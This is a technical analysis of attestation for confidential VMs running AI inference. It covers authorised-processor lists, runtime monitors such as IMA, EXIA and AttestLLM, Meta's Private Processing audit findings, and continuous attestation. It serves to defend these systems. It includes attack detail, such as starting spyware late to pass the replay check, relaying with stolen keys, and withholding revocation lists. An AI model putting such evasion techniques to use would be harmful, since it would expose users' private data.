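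However, De Meulemeester and colleagues say that an attacker could still forge the launch measurement of a CVM that the attacker controls. A client deciding whether to connect could accept the forged measurement and send its secrets to the attacker. The mode therefore protects such a client less well than one whose data is already in an honest CVM.

Freshness would be a more complete repair. The old desktop version of SGX had it, but could protect only a limited amount of memory, because the processor needs a counter for every block of data to show which version is current. There are soon too many counters to fit on the chip, so they have to go in ordinary memory, where they need counters of their own, and so on up to a single value that does fit.

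A rough estimate, assuming 64-byte blocks, 8-byte counters and groups of eight, is that protecting 128 megabytes takes seven levels of counters and protecting a terabyte takes twelve. The counters occupy about a seventh as much space as the data. A processor can keep recently used counters on the chip, but reads that need other counters may require several extra memory accesses. Intel and AMD chose weaker encryption that could cover a whole server's memory.

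If the processor also used the counter when encrypting each block, the same value would produce a different ciphertext every time, which would defeat WireTap's dictionary. An observer could still see which addresses a program uses, and MemBuster used those addresses to get information from the old SGX.

Adding freshness protection to future processors wouldn't fix existing servers. Until clients can require processors that have it, they need evidence about who controls a server and where it is.

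### Lists of authorised processors

A verifier that accepts any genuine processor will also accept one that an attacker has bought. The audit of Private Processing raised this problem as TOB-WAPI-10, the second of the two high-severity findings that Meta only partly resolved. Meta's published list of authorised host identities contains the certificates of its own processors. Similarly, Intel says that platform owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold.

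With a list like this, a client can reject a key stolen from a second-hand server, because that server isn't on it. The attacker would have to steal a key from one of Meta's own machines, which is much harder for an outsider.

The list doesn't show the condition of each processor's server. Meta could add a server that already contained an interposer, or an employee could install one later, and the certificate would be the same either way. Publishing the list lets outsiders see which processors Meta has approved, but it can't protect users from Meta itself.

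### Evidence of location and physical security

*Proof of Cloud*, a 2025 paper, compares virtual TPMs with hardware registers to show where a CVM is running. The verifier receives the CVM's TDX quote and a quote from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. If the relevant registers match, the verifier has evidence that the CVM is on one of the provider's machines. An attacker with a stolen Intel key and a computer at home would have no certified TPM to produce the second quote.

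This suits the hospital, which already trusts the provider to guard its buildings. It helps the regulator much less when the company under inspection issues the certificates. The evidence also shows only where a server is, and a server in the right data centre may still contain an interposer.

Physical security therefore has to prevent the tampering that start-up checks miss. After BadRAM, AMD recommended using memory modules that lock the size chip and following good physical security practices. Someone can install an interposer in a few minutes, so a provider has to control access to a server from delivery until it is retired, including during repairs. The provider could require two people to be present whenever someone opens a server, and inspect memory modules before installing them.

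An inspector can't rely on the owner's guards or camera recordings. The inspector would need to examine the server before use, apply seals that the owner can't replace unnoticed, and be present when anyone opens it for maintenance. A broken seal wouldn't prove that someone had attacked the server, but it would give the inspector good reason to reject the server's attestation reports until someone independent had examined the hardware. The inspector should also stop accepting the old attestation key, because anyone who had stolen it could still use it after the server was resealed.

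## What can runtime checks detect?

Seals and inspections can protect a server's hardware, but most changes to a CVM after launch happen in its software. Runtime attestation is evidence about what a system has loaded or received since launch, or how its state has changed. A monitor can collect this evidence by recording programs as they start, recording input as it arrives, or examining memory.

Suppose an attacker exploits the faulty request parser in the inference server described earlier. A log of the programs that ran might show a tool the attacker started. A record of input would contain the malicious request. A memory check might find that the attacker had changed the model's weights.

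### Programs as they start

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes each file its policy covers when software runs the file, opens it or maps it into memory. IMA adds the hash to a list and extends a TPM register with it, so a verifier can replay the list as it would a boot event log.

*Securing Confidential VMs in Public Clouds* (Asadujjaman, Pontes et al., 2024) adapted IMA to Intel TDX. The researchers examined TDX services from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba and found that none recorded applications in the hardware's registers. An attacker with server access could therefore replace a program that starts at boot, and the CVM would still pass attestation. The researchers changed the kernel so that IMA extends RTMR2 with each hash. This worked on Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, but Azure blocked the instruction a CVM needs to extend the register.

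The final register value is hard to predict because even a temporary file created late in the boot process can change it. Asadujjaman and colleagues therefore calculate in advance the value that an approved sequence of programs would produce. Their verifier replays the list one entry at a time and accepts the CVM as soon as the running result matches that value. The table applies this rule to an approved sequence of programs A, B and C.

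| Entries in the list | Result |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | Match after C |
| A, B, C, temporary file | Match after C |
| A, spyware, B, C | No match |
| B, A, C | No match, although nothing is wrong |
| A, B, C, spyware | Match after C, so the spyware passes |

The last row shows a serious gap in the published search, which ignores everything after the match. An attacker only has to start the spyware late. A verifier could check each later entry against a list of approved hashes, but temporary files would cause false alarms again unless the policy excluded them. The swapped programs in the fourth row could also cause trouble in practice, because Linux starts many services in parallel and their order can vary between boots.

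The change to IMA didn't noticeably lengthen start-up in 30 runs per setting, and searching a list of 1,978 entries took 0.022 seconds.

IMA records what a file contained when it was loaded, but not what happens to the running program afterwards. If an attacker takes over the inference server through its parser, the server's entry stays the same. IMA would add an entry for the attacker's tool only if the tool came from a file that the policy covers.

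### Recording containers and build jobs

IMA keeps one list for the whole CVM. If several customers share the CVM, a customer who checks the list can see what the others are running. Galanou and colleagues built Full Trust Alchemist, which keeps separate records for each workload. Their prototype runs on SEV-SNP.

1. The initrd verifies the root file system, much as dstack's does, and mounts it as read-only.
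2. A program called the policy enforcer loads several small programs into the kernel using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs checked code at chosen points in the kernel. These programs restrict who can open the evidence files and who can load more eBPF code.
3. When a customer deploys a container, a recorder hashes its image, its deployment file and its policy. It also logs later configuration commands under the name of the workload.
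4. A client names a workload and sends a nonce. The system gathers the matching records and signs them with a key whose public half is in the AMD hardware report.

The same design can record how a program was built. During a build, IMA hashes the compilers and scripts, and an eBPF program logs the address and version of any source code that git fetches. A verifier can then detect a build that used a malicious copy of the intended source repository.

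Checking a root file system of about 2.6 gigabytes added 2.63 seconds to the boot. Producing a report on a workload with 12 small files took about 12 milliseconds, nearly half of it spent waiting for the hardware's signature. Restricting access to the evidence files added no measurable overhead.

IMA's overhead rose sharply when the machine was busy. It slowed builds of the OpenSSL library by 3.4% when 8 ran at once and by 58% when 64 did. Builds of the Linux kernel slowed by up to 62%. The git tracker added almost no delay, but it logs only git commands, while IMA hashes every file its policy covers, so this result doesn't mean that eBPF could replace IMA with little overhead. Galanou and colleagues left tests with machine learning workloads for future work.

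A client who checked these records would find the helper container mentioned earlier if an administrator had added it to the client's own workload. A spying process elsewhere in the CVM might not appear, because the system leaves out other workloads' records. Keeping each customer's records private therefore makes it harder for any one customer to check the whole machine.

### Input as it arrives

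A log of programs won't contain a malicious request, because a request isn't a program. In *EXIA* (NDSS 2026), Huang, Kao and colleagues propose recording the input instead, a method they call External-Input Attestation. They observe that attacks that corrupt a program's memory begin with an unexpected write from outside. Some of these attacks inject new code. Others make the program run its existing code in the wrong order or change only its data, which leaves a list of approved programs unchanged.

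Their main prototype uses AMD's virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs), which divide a CVM into four layers. VMPL0 has the most power and VMPL3 the least. The monitor runs at VMPL0, the protected application at VMPL2, and the operating system at VMPL3, where it can't read the application's memory. An input then takes this route:

1. A program at VMPL3 passes the input to the monitor.
2. The monitor copies the input into a buffer that VMPL3 can't reach. It hashes the copy and adds the result to a running hash, using the same kind of extend rule as a measurement register.
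3. The monitor sets a flag to show that the input is new.
4. The application checks the flag, reads the input and clears the flag. If the flag isn't set, the application stops, because someone may be replaying an old input.
5. The user receives the running hash with the reply and compares it with a hash calculated from the inputs the user sent.

The monitor hashes its own copy of each input, so the operating system can't change the input between the check and its use. The monitor also adds each input to a running hash before the application processes it, so an application taken over by a malicious request can't erase that request from the hash.

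The second prototype uses Penglai, a TEE for RISC-V processors. Penglai passes input through a memory page that the host and the application cannot both access at the same time. After access moves from the host to the application, trusted firmware hashes the page. This needed about 200 lines of trusted code, compared with about 2,000 on SEV-SNP.

| Task | Prototype | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Training two small image models | SEV-SNP | 0.44–5.89% |
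| Running the same image models | SEV-SNP | 0.53–18.30% |
| Training GPT-2 with 124 million parameters | Penglai | 0.47% |
| Database commands | Penglai | 0.29–1.38% |
| Managing and using encryption keys | Penglai | 0.06–2.14% |

The image models lost the least time when they processed many images at once. The Penglai tests ran in an emulator, so their figures may not carry over to a real processor. Neither prototype served a modern language model on a GPU.

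On SEV-SNP, hashing took 1.51 milliseconds per 4 kilobytes. That hardly matters for a typed prompt, but hashing the 16 gigabytes of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model at the same rate would take more than an hour and a half. Huang and colleagues suggest parallel or hardware-assisted hashing. They also mention hashing a random sample of the inputs, which could miss a manipulated one.

A matching hash means that the application received the expected inputs in the expected order, but not that it handled them correctly. If the user's own prompt triggers a bug, the hashes still match, and Huang and colleagues treat the result as a reliability problem. They also exclude attacks that only read data, such as side channels.

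### What this means for private chats

The verifier has to know every input to calculate the expected hash. Huang and colleagues therefore limit their system to applications that use public data, serve a single user, or have several users willing to share their inputs with one another. An ordinary chat service with private prompts fits none of these.

Suppose Alice and Ben use the same inference server. Alice sends a prompt, Ben sends one, and then Alice sends another. The running hash covers all three, so Alice can't calculate it without knowing something about Ben's prompt. The service could give her the digest of Ben's prompt, which would let her complete the calculation. But she couldn't tell from the digest whether the prompt came from Ben or was an attack that the host had inserted. If Ben's prompt was short, she might also discover it by hashing likely guesses.

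The service could instead run a separate copy of the application for each user, with its own running hash. This would fit the method, but it would prevent the server from processing many users' requests together, which is how AI services keep their GPUs busy. Alice would also need to account for inputs she didn't write, such as the system prompt and any web pages the model reads. The service could publish a digest of the system prompt, but it would have to show her the web pages, or she couldn't tell a real page from a malicious substitute.

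External-Input Attestation suits a safety auditor much better. An auditor who runs a benchmark inside a TEE chooses all the questions, so they can easily calculate the expected hash. They could then use it to confirm that nobody had added a question or changed the order.

### Model layers in memory

Some attacks on a model wouldn't appear in either kind of log. For example, an attacker who already has control could change the weights directly in memory. To detect this, the monitor has to check the weights themselves.

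*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a model while it runs on phones and similar devices, rather than in a cloud CVM. The model runs in the ordinary part of the device, and a TEE checks it from time to time. This is meant to stop resellers and others from replacing the model that the device maker installed.

Before selling the device, the maker slightly adjusts each layer of the model so that its output contains a hidden signature, called a watermark, when the layer receives certain secret inputs. The TEE later checks for the watermark:

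1. A timer in the TEE starts a round of checks at regular intervals, by default after every 100 tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time).
2. The TEE chooses a few layers at random and receives copies of them.
3. It gives these layers the secret inputs and reads the watermark from their outputs.
4. If any part of the watermark is wrong, it blocks the model and resets the device.

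The checks made each token take 8–9% longer on average and used about 7% more energy. Running the whole model inside the TEE would have added 473% or 626% to the time per token, depending on the number of bits per weight.

Checking a few layers at a time takes little compute, but it can take many rounds to find an altered one. Suppose a hypothetical model has 80 layers and an attacker has changed one of them. If each round samples 4 different layers at random, the chance that a round misses the altered layer is 76/80, or 95%. The rounds are independent, so the chance that all *r* rounds miss it is 0.95 to the power *r*, which first falls below 1% after 90 rounds.

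| Rounds | Tokens at one round per 100 | Chance of missing 1 altered layer | Chance of missing 4 altered layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95% | 81% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 60% | 12% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 36% | 1.5% |
| 90 | 9,000 | 0.99% | Almost zero |

Sampling would take 20 rounds on average to find the single altered layer, and a user could read several answers from the altered model before then. Sampling is therefore better suited to finding a lasting change than to protecting the next reply.

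Zhang and colleagues give a more encouraging figure, a 0.7% chance of evasion over a conversation of 1,000 tokens, assuming the attacker has changed 4 of a model's 36 layers. If the attacker had changed only one layer, the chance would be about 31% with the same settings.

These odds also assume that the TEE always detects an altered layer when it samples one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by retraining four layers of a Llama model, and all four failed the check. But the watermark covers only a layer's outputs for certain inputs. A smaller change might leave those outputs unchanged, whereas a hash of the layer would detect any change.

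An attacker could also keep the original model to pass the checks while using a different one to answer the user. To prevent this, AttestLLM tracks the memory that belongs to the running model. It relies on the device's operating system to report changes to that memory accurately.

A cloud version would have a similar problem. The weights are in the GPU's memory, so a monitor in the CVM would have to get copies through the GPU driver. An attacker who controlled the driver could supply the original layers instead of the altered ones.

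### Can a compromised kernel fake the evidence?

The main objection to runtime checks is that an attacker who takes over the kernel can also control the monitor inside it. CVMs make this worse, according to the project page for *00SEVen*, a tool for inspecting them. Security software can watch an ordinary virtual machine from the host, where an intruder inside the machine can't reach it. A CVM blocks the host's view, and a monitor inside the CVM has no protection from an attacker who has already compromised the CVM.

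The damage a malicious kernel can do depends on where the monitor keeps its records. With the TDX version of IMA, the kernel can stop recording new programs, but it can't remove earlier entries from the hardware register. SEV-SNP has no such register. Full Trust Alchemist keeps its log and signing key in the CVM, where the kernel controls access to them. An attacker who controlled that kernel could probably rewrite the whole log and sign the new version.

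An attacker might be able to act before the monitor starts. Malicious ACPI bytecode, as in BadAML, could alter an unprotected kernel before IMA records its first program.

One option is to run the monitor in the same CVM but at a higher privilege level than the operating system. On SEV-SNP, that layer usually contains a small program called the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), which runs at VMPL0. According to *AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* (2026), the launch measurement covers the SVSM, and a compromised kernel can't read or change the SVSM's memory. Some CVMs run the operating system at VMPL0, which is simpler but loses this separation.

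*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) uses the SVSM to check programs. When software tries to run a program or load a library, the Linux kernel sends a request to a monitor in the SVSM. The monitor reads the code from memory, hashes it and compares the hash with a signed policy. It then sends the kernel a decision to allow or block the code, and records that decision in a log that the kernel can't alter.

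With the policy in force, a 4-kilobyte program took 1.11 times as long to start as it did without the system, and a 1-megabyte program took 9.19 times as long. The delay would hardly matter on an inference server that runs for weeks, but it would on a build server that constantly starts new programs. The monitor also blocks code that a program generates in memory, because there is no file to compare it with. This could be a problem for AI software that compiles code as it runs.

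The separation in PS-UIE protects the monitor and its log, but it doesn't ensure that requests reach the monitor. Mao and Chang assume that the kernel faithfully forwards each request. A compromised kernel could run the program without forwarding the request, which would leave the log genuine but incomplete.

The hardware could help close this gap. VMPL0 can control which memory pages less privileged layers may execute. Mao and Chang describe an earlier system that uses these permissions to protect the code of kernel modules. If a monitor withheld execute permission from every new page until it had checked the contents, the kernel couldn't avoid the check by not reporting the page. The kernel could still misuse code that the monitor had already approved.

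The privileged monitor can also examine memory without waiting for a request. *00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) describes an agent that reads the CVM's memory and processor registers for its owner. The agent can also pause the system or react when software accesses a chosen page. A rootkit (malicious software that hides inside the operating system) can't alter the agent, but the agent still has to find the rootkit among everything else in memory.

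| System | Where the monitor runs | What a compromised kernel could still do |
|---|---|---|
| IMA on TDX | In the kernel | Stop recording new programs |
| Full Trust Alchemist | In the kernel and in programs it controls | Rewrite the log and sign it |
| PS-UIE | At VMPL0, with requests from the kernel | Run a program without sending a request |
| 00SEVen | In a more privileged layer | Hide an attack where the agent doesn't look |
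| EXIA on SEV-SNP | At VMPL0, with the application at VMPL2 | Send malicious input, which the monitor records |

EXIA is in the strongest position because it doesn't require any trust in the operating system. But developers have to run their application separately from the operating system and limit it to known inputs.

A privileged monitor also depends on the host to let it run. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that each virtual processor runs at only one VMPL at a time, and that software in the CVM can ask the hypervisor to switch levels. A hostile hypervisor could ignore the request. In PS-UIE, an honest kernel would then wait, and the program wouldn't start. But a monitor that inspects memory every few minutes could miss an attack while the host kept it idle. The client should therefore treat a missing or late answer as a failed check.

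The need for cloud providers' support is a further obstacle. 00SEVen needs changes to the hypervisor, which a customer can't make on a rented server. Galanou and colleagues chose not to use an SVSM because it requires changes throughout the CVM's software. If the provider supplies the privileged layer, customers may face the same problem as with Microsoft's closed-source paravisor on Azure.

Intel's equivalent is TDX partitioning, which Google's engineers reviewed in TDX 1.5. A small hypervisor inside the CVM runs the ordinary operating system as a nested virtual machine, so the monitor can sit in the hypervisor, where the operating system can't reach it. Huang and colleagues say this could bring EXIA to TDX, but they didn't build it. The evidence for privileged monitors is therefore stronger on AMD, where researchers have built working prototypes and measured their overhead.

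Moving the monitor makes it harder to attack, but the launch measurement still shows only which monitor started, not whether an attacker has since exploited a bug in it. PS-UIE adds about 2,500 lines of code to the SVSM. That is far less than an operating system contains, so it's easier to review, but each new feature in the privileged layer adds code that an attacker could exploit.

### Preventing changes instead

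A service can also prevent changes instead of recording them. This protection works even if no verifier is watching. With a log, a client has to notice a suspicious entry and stop sending data, and by then the attacker may already have read some of it.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a service built largely around prevention. It runs AI models for iPhones, iPads and Macs when a task needs a larger model than the device can handle. Gruber (2024) quotes Apple's explanation of how it limits what its own staff can do:

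- The servers have no remote shell, so an administrator can't log in and type commands.
- They have no interactive debugging and can't enter Developer Mode, and Apple leaves out the tools that debugging would need.
- Code signing prevents such tools from loading additional code.

The contents page of Apple's security guide, as copied by ConductAtlas, lists an appendix on the format of "trust caches", which are lists of code that Apple's systems may run. Together with a read-only system image, a trust cache stops an administrator from adding a program to a running server. On a service that allowed shells and new containers, a monitor could only report that an administrator had added one.

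The table compares how the methods would handle four attacks on a running service. "Restricted execution" means a read-only image, no shell and a fixed list of permitted code.

| Attack | Program log | Input hash | Sampling of layers | Restricted execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator starts a spying container | Records it | Misses it | Misses it | Blocks it |
| The host sends a request that exploits a bug in approved code | Misses it | Detects it if the verifier knows all the inputs | Misses it | Doesn't block it, but limits what the attacker can run next |
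| An attacker changes weights in memory | Misses it | Misses the change itself | Finds it eventually | Doesn't block it, because weights are data |
| An approved program leaks data by design | Shows only that it started | Misses it | Misses it | Allows it |

Restricted execution is the best defence against the first attack, which is most likely to come from an insider with ordinary administrator tools. It is much less effective once an attacker has found a bug in approved code. The attacker may not need to run a new program if the inference server already has the keys and the users' messages in its memory.

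Apple doesn't claim that its restrictions rule this out. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists attacks through users' requests among the threats Apple wants researchers to investigate. Apple offers up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges and reaches request data. The guide's contents page also lists services whose configuration Apple can update while a server is running, so even this restricted system accepts some input after it starts.

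Prevention also makes the operator's work harder, because engineers can't log in to investigate a fault and have to release a new image to add even a small tool. This may be too restrictive for a company that changes its software several times a day, but a service that runs one inference program could manage more easily.

A service can combine restrictions with a log, and the restrictions make the log much easier to check. On the general-purpose system that Asadujjaman and colleagues tested, IMA produced almost 2,000 entries, and a verifier would need to know which were harmless. If a server may run only 40 listed programs, a single unlisted entry is enough reason to stop trusting the server.

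## How long can a client rely on an attestation?

In the working day described earlier, the client accepts a report at 14:01 and relies on it until 17:00. To do so safely, it must check that the report is new, that it belongs to this connection, and that the system has not changed since. A well-designed protocol lets the client check the first two, but the third is much harder to check.

### One theft that never expired

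Before it was repaired, Private Processing couldn't show clients that an attestation report was new. WhatsApp connects to the service over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and the server presents a certificate when the connection begins. Meta put the report inside this certificate, and the report contained a hash of the certificate's public key. But nothing in the report came from the client, so anyone who held the certificate and its private key could present the same report to any number of clients.

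Hess and colleagues rated this finding, TOB-WAPI-7, as high severity. An attacker who broke into a CVM once could copy the certificate and key and impersonate that CVM indefinitely on an ordinary computer. At the time, the client also accepted any genuine AMD processor, so the attacker could carry out the break-in on a server they had bought.

In the auditors' scenario, the attackers are Meta engineers who can change network settings but can't reach the Private Processing servers. They steal a key from their own machine and install a relay inside Meta's network. The relay uses the stolen key to complete the handshake with the client, then opens its own connection to the real service. It logs everything that passes through while users still get normal answers.

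Many attacks on TEEs are hard to repeat because tampering with memory can be unreliable and some side channels need millions of signatures to reveal a key. An attacker might succeed once on a workbench but never on a production server. Trail of Bits adds that stolen TLS session keys normally expose only one session. Without a nonce, however, one successful attack was enough to create a permanent back door.

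### Meta's repair and a tighter binding

The client's first handshake message contains a random value called the client random, which now serves as the nonce. For each connection request, the CVM generates a new key pair and obtains a report that covers both the public key and the nonce. The client rejects the connection if either value is wrong.

A copied certificate now fails because it contains the nonce from another connection. An attacker who forwards the client's nonce to a genuine CVM also fails, because the attacker lacks the private key that matches the CVM's report.

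This last protection depends on the private key staying secret during the handshake. Trail of Bits recommends attesting a value derived from the handshake transcript, the record of all messages exchanged. An attacker in the middle must run separate handshakes with the client and the CVM. The attacker can copy the client random from one handshake to the other, but must contribute different key material to each in order to read the traffic, so the transcripts differ. Evidence made for one connection would then fail on the other, even if the attacker had stolen the certificate's private key.

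The auditors point to an IETF draft that takes this approach. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending the evidence after the handshake, in a message that proves identity within an existing TLS connection. The draft is still at an early stage, and the responsible working group has not adopted it. The group's page, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, lists revision 04, dated 19 September 2026, as a related draft, along with another unadopted draft on attestation in TLS. The only document the group has adopted is Mihalcea's *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (2026), which discusses goals and does not specify a protocol.

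In slides for a March 2026 meeting, Sardar and colleagues list implementers interested in the proposal, including Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast. *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation* (Reddy and Tschofenig, 2026) proposes a way to carry the messages without changing TLS. But anyone who builds on these drafts now may have to change their software later.

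*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) cites formal analysis that found relay attacks on some designs that send evidence during the handshake. Meta's design also sends evidence then, because the report is in the certificate. This is a good reason to analyse Meta's design formally, though it doesn't show that the design is vulnerable.

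Whatever the timing, the binding fails if something between the client and the CVM decrypts the traffic. Many load balancers and web firewalls decrypt it to inspect requests. The client's encrypted connection then ends at the load balancer or firewall, whose key isn't in the CVM's report. Spina and colleagues recommend load balancers that forward traffic without decrypting it, or a second encrypted channel, inside the first, that ends in the CVM.

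### A new report about an old launch

Even a new attestation report carries the digest measured when the CVM launched. If a CVM launches at 09:00 and an attacker takes it over at noon, a client that connects at 14:00 will still accept it. Meta therefore claims too much when it writes that new evidence for each session ensures that clients "can maintain trust on the CVMs at all times".

The repair therefore stops some attackers and not others.

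| What the attacker has | Before the repair | With a nonce and a new key for each connection |
|---|---|---|
| An old report and its private key | Client accepts | Client rejects |
| A processor's stolen attestation key | Client accepts | Client accepts, unless it can rule out that processor |
| Control of an approved CVM that is still running | Client accepts | Client accepts |

In the last case, the repair forces the attacker to keep control of the CVM. This gives the operator more chances to notice the intrusion, but the client learns nothing about it.

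A client can also carry old evidence into a new connection. TLS lets a returning client resume with a shorter handshake, using a secret from the earlier session. Spina and colleagues point out that this can create new encryption keys without a new attestation. A client that attested the CVM at 14:01 and resumed at 16:50 would be relying on evidence almost three hours old. Spina and colleagues suggest turning resumption off, limiting it to the interval between attestations, or checking the CVM's current status before sending data.

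One form of resumption lets the client send data in its first message. An attacker can record that message and resend it, perhaps to a different CVM if several share the same resumption keys. Spina and colleagues say attested services must refuse data sent in the first message.

### How long a withdrawn artifact stays acceptable

Approved software can become unsafe without changing. When the auditors reviewed Private Processing, the transparency proofs for its artifacts never expired (TOB-WAPI-21). If researchers found a flaw in a CVM image and Meta replaced the image, a malicious employee could later start the old one, and clients would still accept it.

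Proofs now expire after a period that depends on the type of artifact. Hess and colleagues give three weeks for CVM images, and Meta says proofs for models last for months. The auditors suggested 24 hours as a long-term goal. In Meta's present design, the proof for a CVM's own image arrives through the channel that closes after boot, so a 24-hour limit would require rebooting every CVM daily or delivering the proof through a channel that stays open.

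For urgent cases, Meta publishes a revocation list every 3 hours, and each signature is valid for 24 hours. The CVM includes the list in its evidence, and the client checks that none of the artifacts is on it. Meta says the attestation agent always uses the latest list, but the agent can only use lists it has received through the host.

The following example uses invented times.

| Time | Event |
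|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Cloudflare signs a list that doesn't include artifact X |
| Monday 09:10 | Meta decides to revoke X |
| Monday 12:00 | Cloudflare signs a new list that includes X |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The signature on Monday's 09:00 list expires |

If the host delivers the new list at once, new clients reject X from 12:00, less than three hours after the decision. If the host withholds it, the CVM can keep presenting the 09:00 list, and clients will accept X until Tuesday morning, 23 hours and 50 minutes after the decision. When the host withholds the list, the delay between decision and rejection is 21 to 24 hours, depending on when in the three-hour cycle Meta decides.

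This range is inferred from Meta's stated policy. It assumes that lists appear on schedule and that Cloudflare doesn't sign another list without X. A dishonest employee who could submit such a list would restart the 24 hours, although the public log would show the submission. Meta's white paper also says that revocation lists are "refreshed daily". If that describes how often a CVM receives them, even an honest host could take about a day to deliver a new list, but the 24-hour maximum would stay the same.

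The limit applies only to new connections. A client that connects at 08:59 on Tuesday could keep sending data to X for as long as the connection lasts.

Regular reboots limit a different risk, that an intruder stays in a running CVM. Meta's CVMs keep no lasting data, so a reboot should remove an intruder who exists only in memory, though the intruder can return if the flaw is still there. Meta doesn't say how often it reboots them, but the expiry rule suggests an upper limit. Clients reject the proof for a CVM's image after three weeks, and the CVM can get a new proof only by rebooting, so an uncompromised CVM should be unable to serve new clients for more than three weeks without a reboot. This is also an inference, and the three-week figure dates from 2025.

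### Who controls the clock?

A client can check a nonce without a clock because it only has to recognise its own random value. Checking an expiry date requires a clock that the host can't set. If the host could turn an orchestrator's clock back by two days, the orchestrator would accept a predictor whose revocation list had expired the day before.

SEV-SNP's Secure TSC is a counter of elapsed time that the hypervisor can't influence. It doesn't give the date, so Meta's CVMs also fetch an authenticated timestamp at boot, using a secure version of the internet's time protocol. They then add the elapsed time to that timestamp.

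The client also sends its own time, and the orchestrator uses the later of that and its own clock. This is sensible because a later time can only make more artifacts expire. If one clock is two days slow and the other is correct, the orchestrator uses the correct one. If a phone's clock runs far ahead, the orchestrator might reject valid predictors, which would interrupt the service but not expose any data.

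The rule covers the orchestrator's checks on other CVMs, but the client's check of the orchestrator presumably relies on the phone's clock. If that clock were two days slow, the phone might accept an expired revocation list, though the host cannot directly set the clock.

### MITRE's draft for continuous attestation

None of these measures lets a client detect that someone altered a CVM's software at noon. The framework by Spina and colleagues is meant to do this by repeating the checks throughout the CVM's life. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, wrote it with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary. It uses the three layers of evidence mentioned in the first section.

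| Layer | What it establishes | When the checks happen | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The TEE is genuine and its firmware is approved | With each hardware report | Pass or fail |
| Image | The loaded software is the approved software | At boot and when containers change | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | The kernel is intact and programs behave as expected | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert or fail |

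If any layer fails, the whole system fails. An alert records unusual behaviour without withdrawing trust, so operators can adjust their rules before enforcing them.

The kinds of monitor described in the previous section could supply the evidence. A program inside or beside the TEE compares this evidence with the reference values and sends a signed result with a number that rises each time, so nobody can replay an old "pass". If no evidence arrives for two intervals (two minutes by default), the system counts as failed. After a reboot, the verifier has to establish trust from scratch.

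The framework doesn't give AI a separate layer. It adds these checks to the image and runtime layers:

- **Weights.** The files can exceed 100 gigabytes, so the framework avoids hashing them at boot. The CVM decrypts them with a method that fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file.
- **Instructions and filters.** The CVM hashes system prompts, filter rules and safety policies as it loads them.
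- **Outside data.** A signed list names the databases and document collections that the model may consult. A monitor then looks for connections to anything else.
- **Behaviour.** A monitor watches the inference program's network connections and its requests to the operating system.

Spina and colleagues say the method for weights gives the same assurance as hashing, which is true for an owner who holds the encryption key. An outsider has less assurance, because anyone with the key could encrypt a different model that would also decrypt without error. The framework also recommends recording a digest, which an outsider could compare. Neither check would detect a change to the weights in GPU memory after decryption. The framework mentions gradual changes in a model's answers but leaves measuring them to outside tools and a later version.

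The document is version 0.9.6, a draft that MITRE published for public comment in May 2026. The working group plans to release a final specification after the review, followed by an open-source reference implementation. The draft gives no test results, so there is no published evidence of the overhead or detection rate of its recommended 60-second default. One section also requires services with the full set of checks to let ordinary users follow the CVM's status during a session, while another makes this optional.

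It excludes physical attacks and attacks that change only a program's data, such as a flag that grants administrator rights. A check that passes every minute therefore wouldn't rule out a memory interposer like DDRop's.

### When a check fails in mid-session

Suppose the runtime check passes at 15:00 and fails at 15:01. The verifier can end the connection, withdraw keys or restart the CVM.

| Response | What it prevents | What it can't undo |
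|---|---|---|
| End the connection | This client sending more data | The loss of data the client has already sent |
| Withdraw keys | The CVM obtaining new keys and credentials | The theft of keys already in the CVM's memory |
| Restart or replace the CVM | The intruder using the running system | The removal of copies to other machines |

The client should end the connection first, because it can do so immediately and without the operator's help. The operator can then stop releasing keys to the CVM and direct new clients elsewhere. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed CVM instead of repairing it, and the replacement has to pass a complete attestation before it receives any keys. If the intruder used a flaw in the approved image, the operator also has to fix the image, because restarting the same one would bring back the flaw.

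Spina and colleagues write that withdrawing keys makes the workload "effectively" inert. This holds only if the CVM has to contact a key server for every operation, because the server can't take back a key it has already released.

None of these responses recovers data that has left the CVM. Even in a one-minute interval, an intruder copying data at an assumed one gigabit per second could take 7.5 gigabytes, almost all of an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per weight. Copying a prompt or an encryption key would take a tiny fraction of a second.

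The client also has to decide how much of its data to treat as exposed. Unless an investigation establishes when the attack began, a cautious client should count everything since its first request at 14:02. Counting only what it sent after the last check passed at 15:00 may not be enough, because that check may have missed an intruder who was already there.

### What frequent checks cost

Attesting a CVM and one GPU took about 1.2 seconds in the EnclaveX tests. A user would notice that delay before every message, but not once per connection. The load on the operator grows with the number of machines. A fleet of 1,000 CVMs with eight GPUs each would produce 9,000 hardware reports per round of attestation, or 150 a second if a round ran every minute. Spina and colleagues leave capacity planning to each operator.

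False alarms could be a bigger problem. A check every 60 seconds means 1,440 checks a day on each CVM. If one check in 100,000 failed by mistake (an invented rate), the same fleet would lose about 14 healthy CVMs a day. Under the rule about missing evidence, a network fault lasting more than two minutes could also make every CVM behind it count as failed. Relaxing the rule would let a hostile host hide a failure for longer by blocking the messages.

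Closer monitoring can also reveal more about users. The framework's runtime evidence includes a CVM's network connections and, optionally, the domain names it looks up, which could show what a user asked the model to research. Keeping the evidence inside the TEE and publishing only the result reduces this risk, but outsiders then have to trust the program that evaluated the evidence. A client's repeated requests for a CVM's status also show the operator when its user is active.

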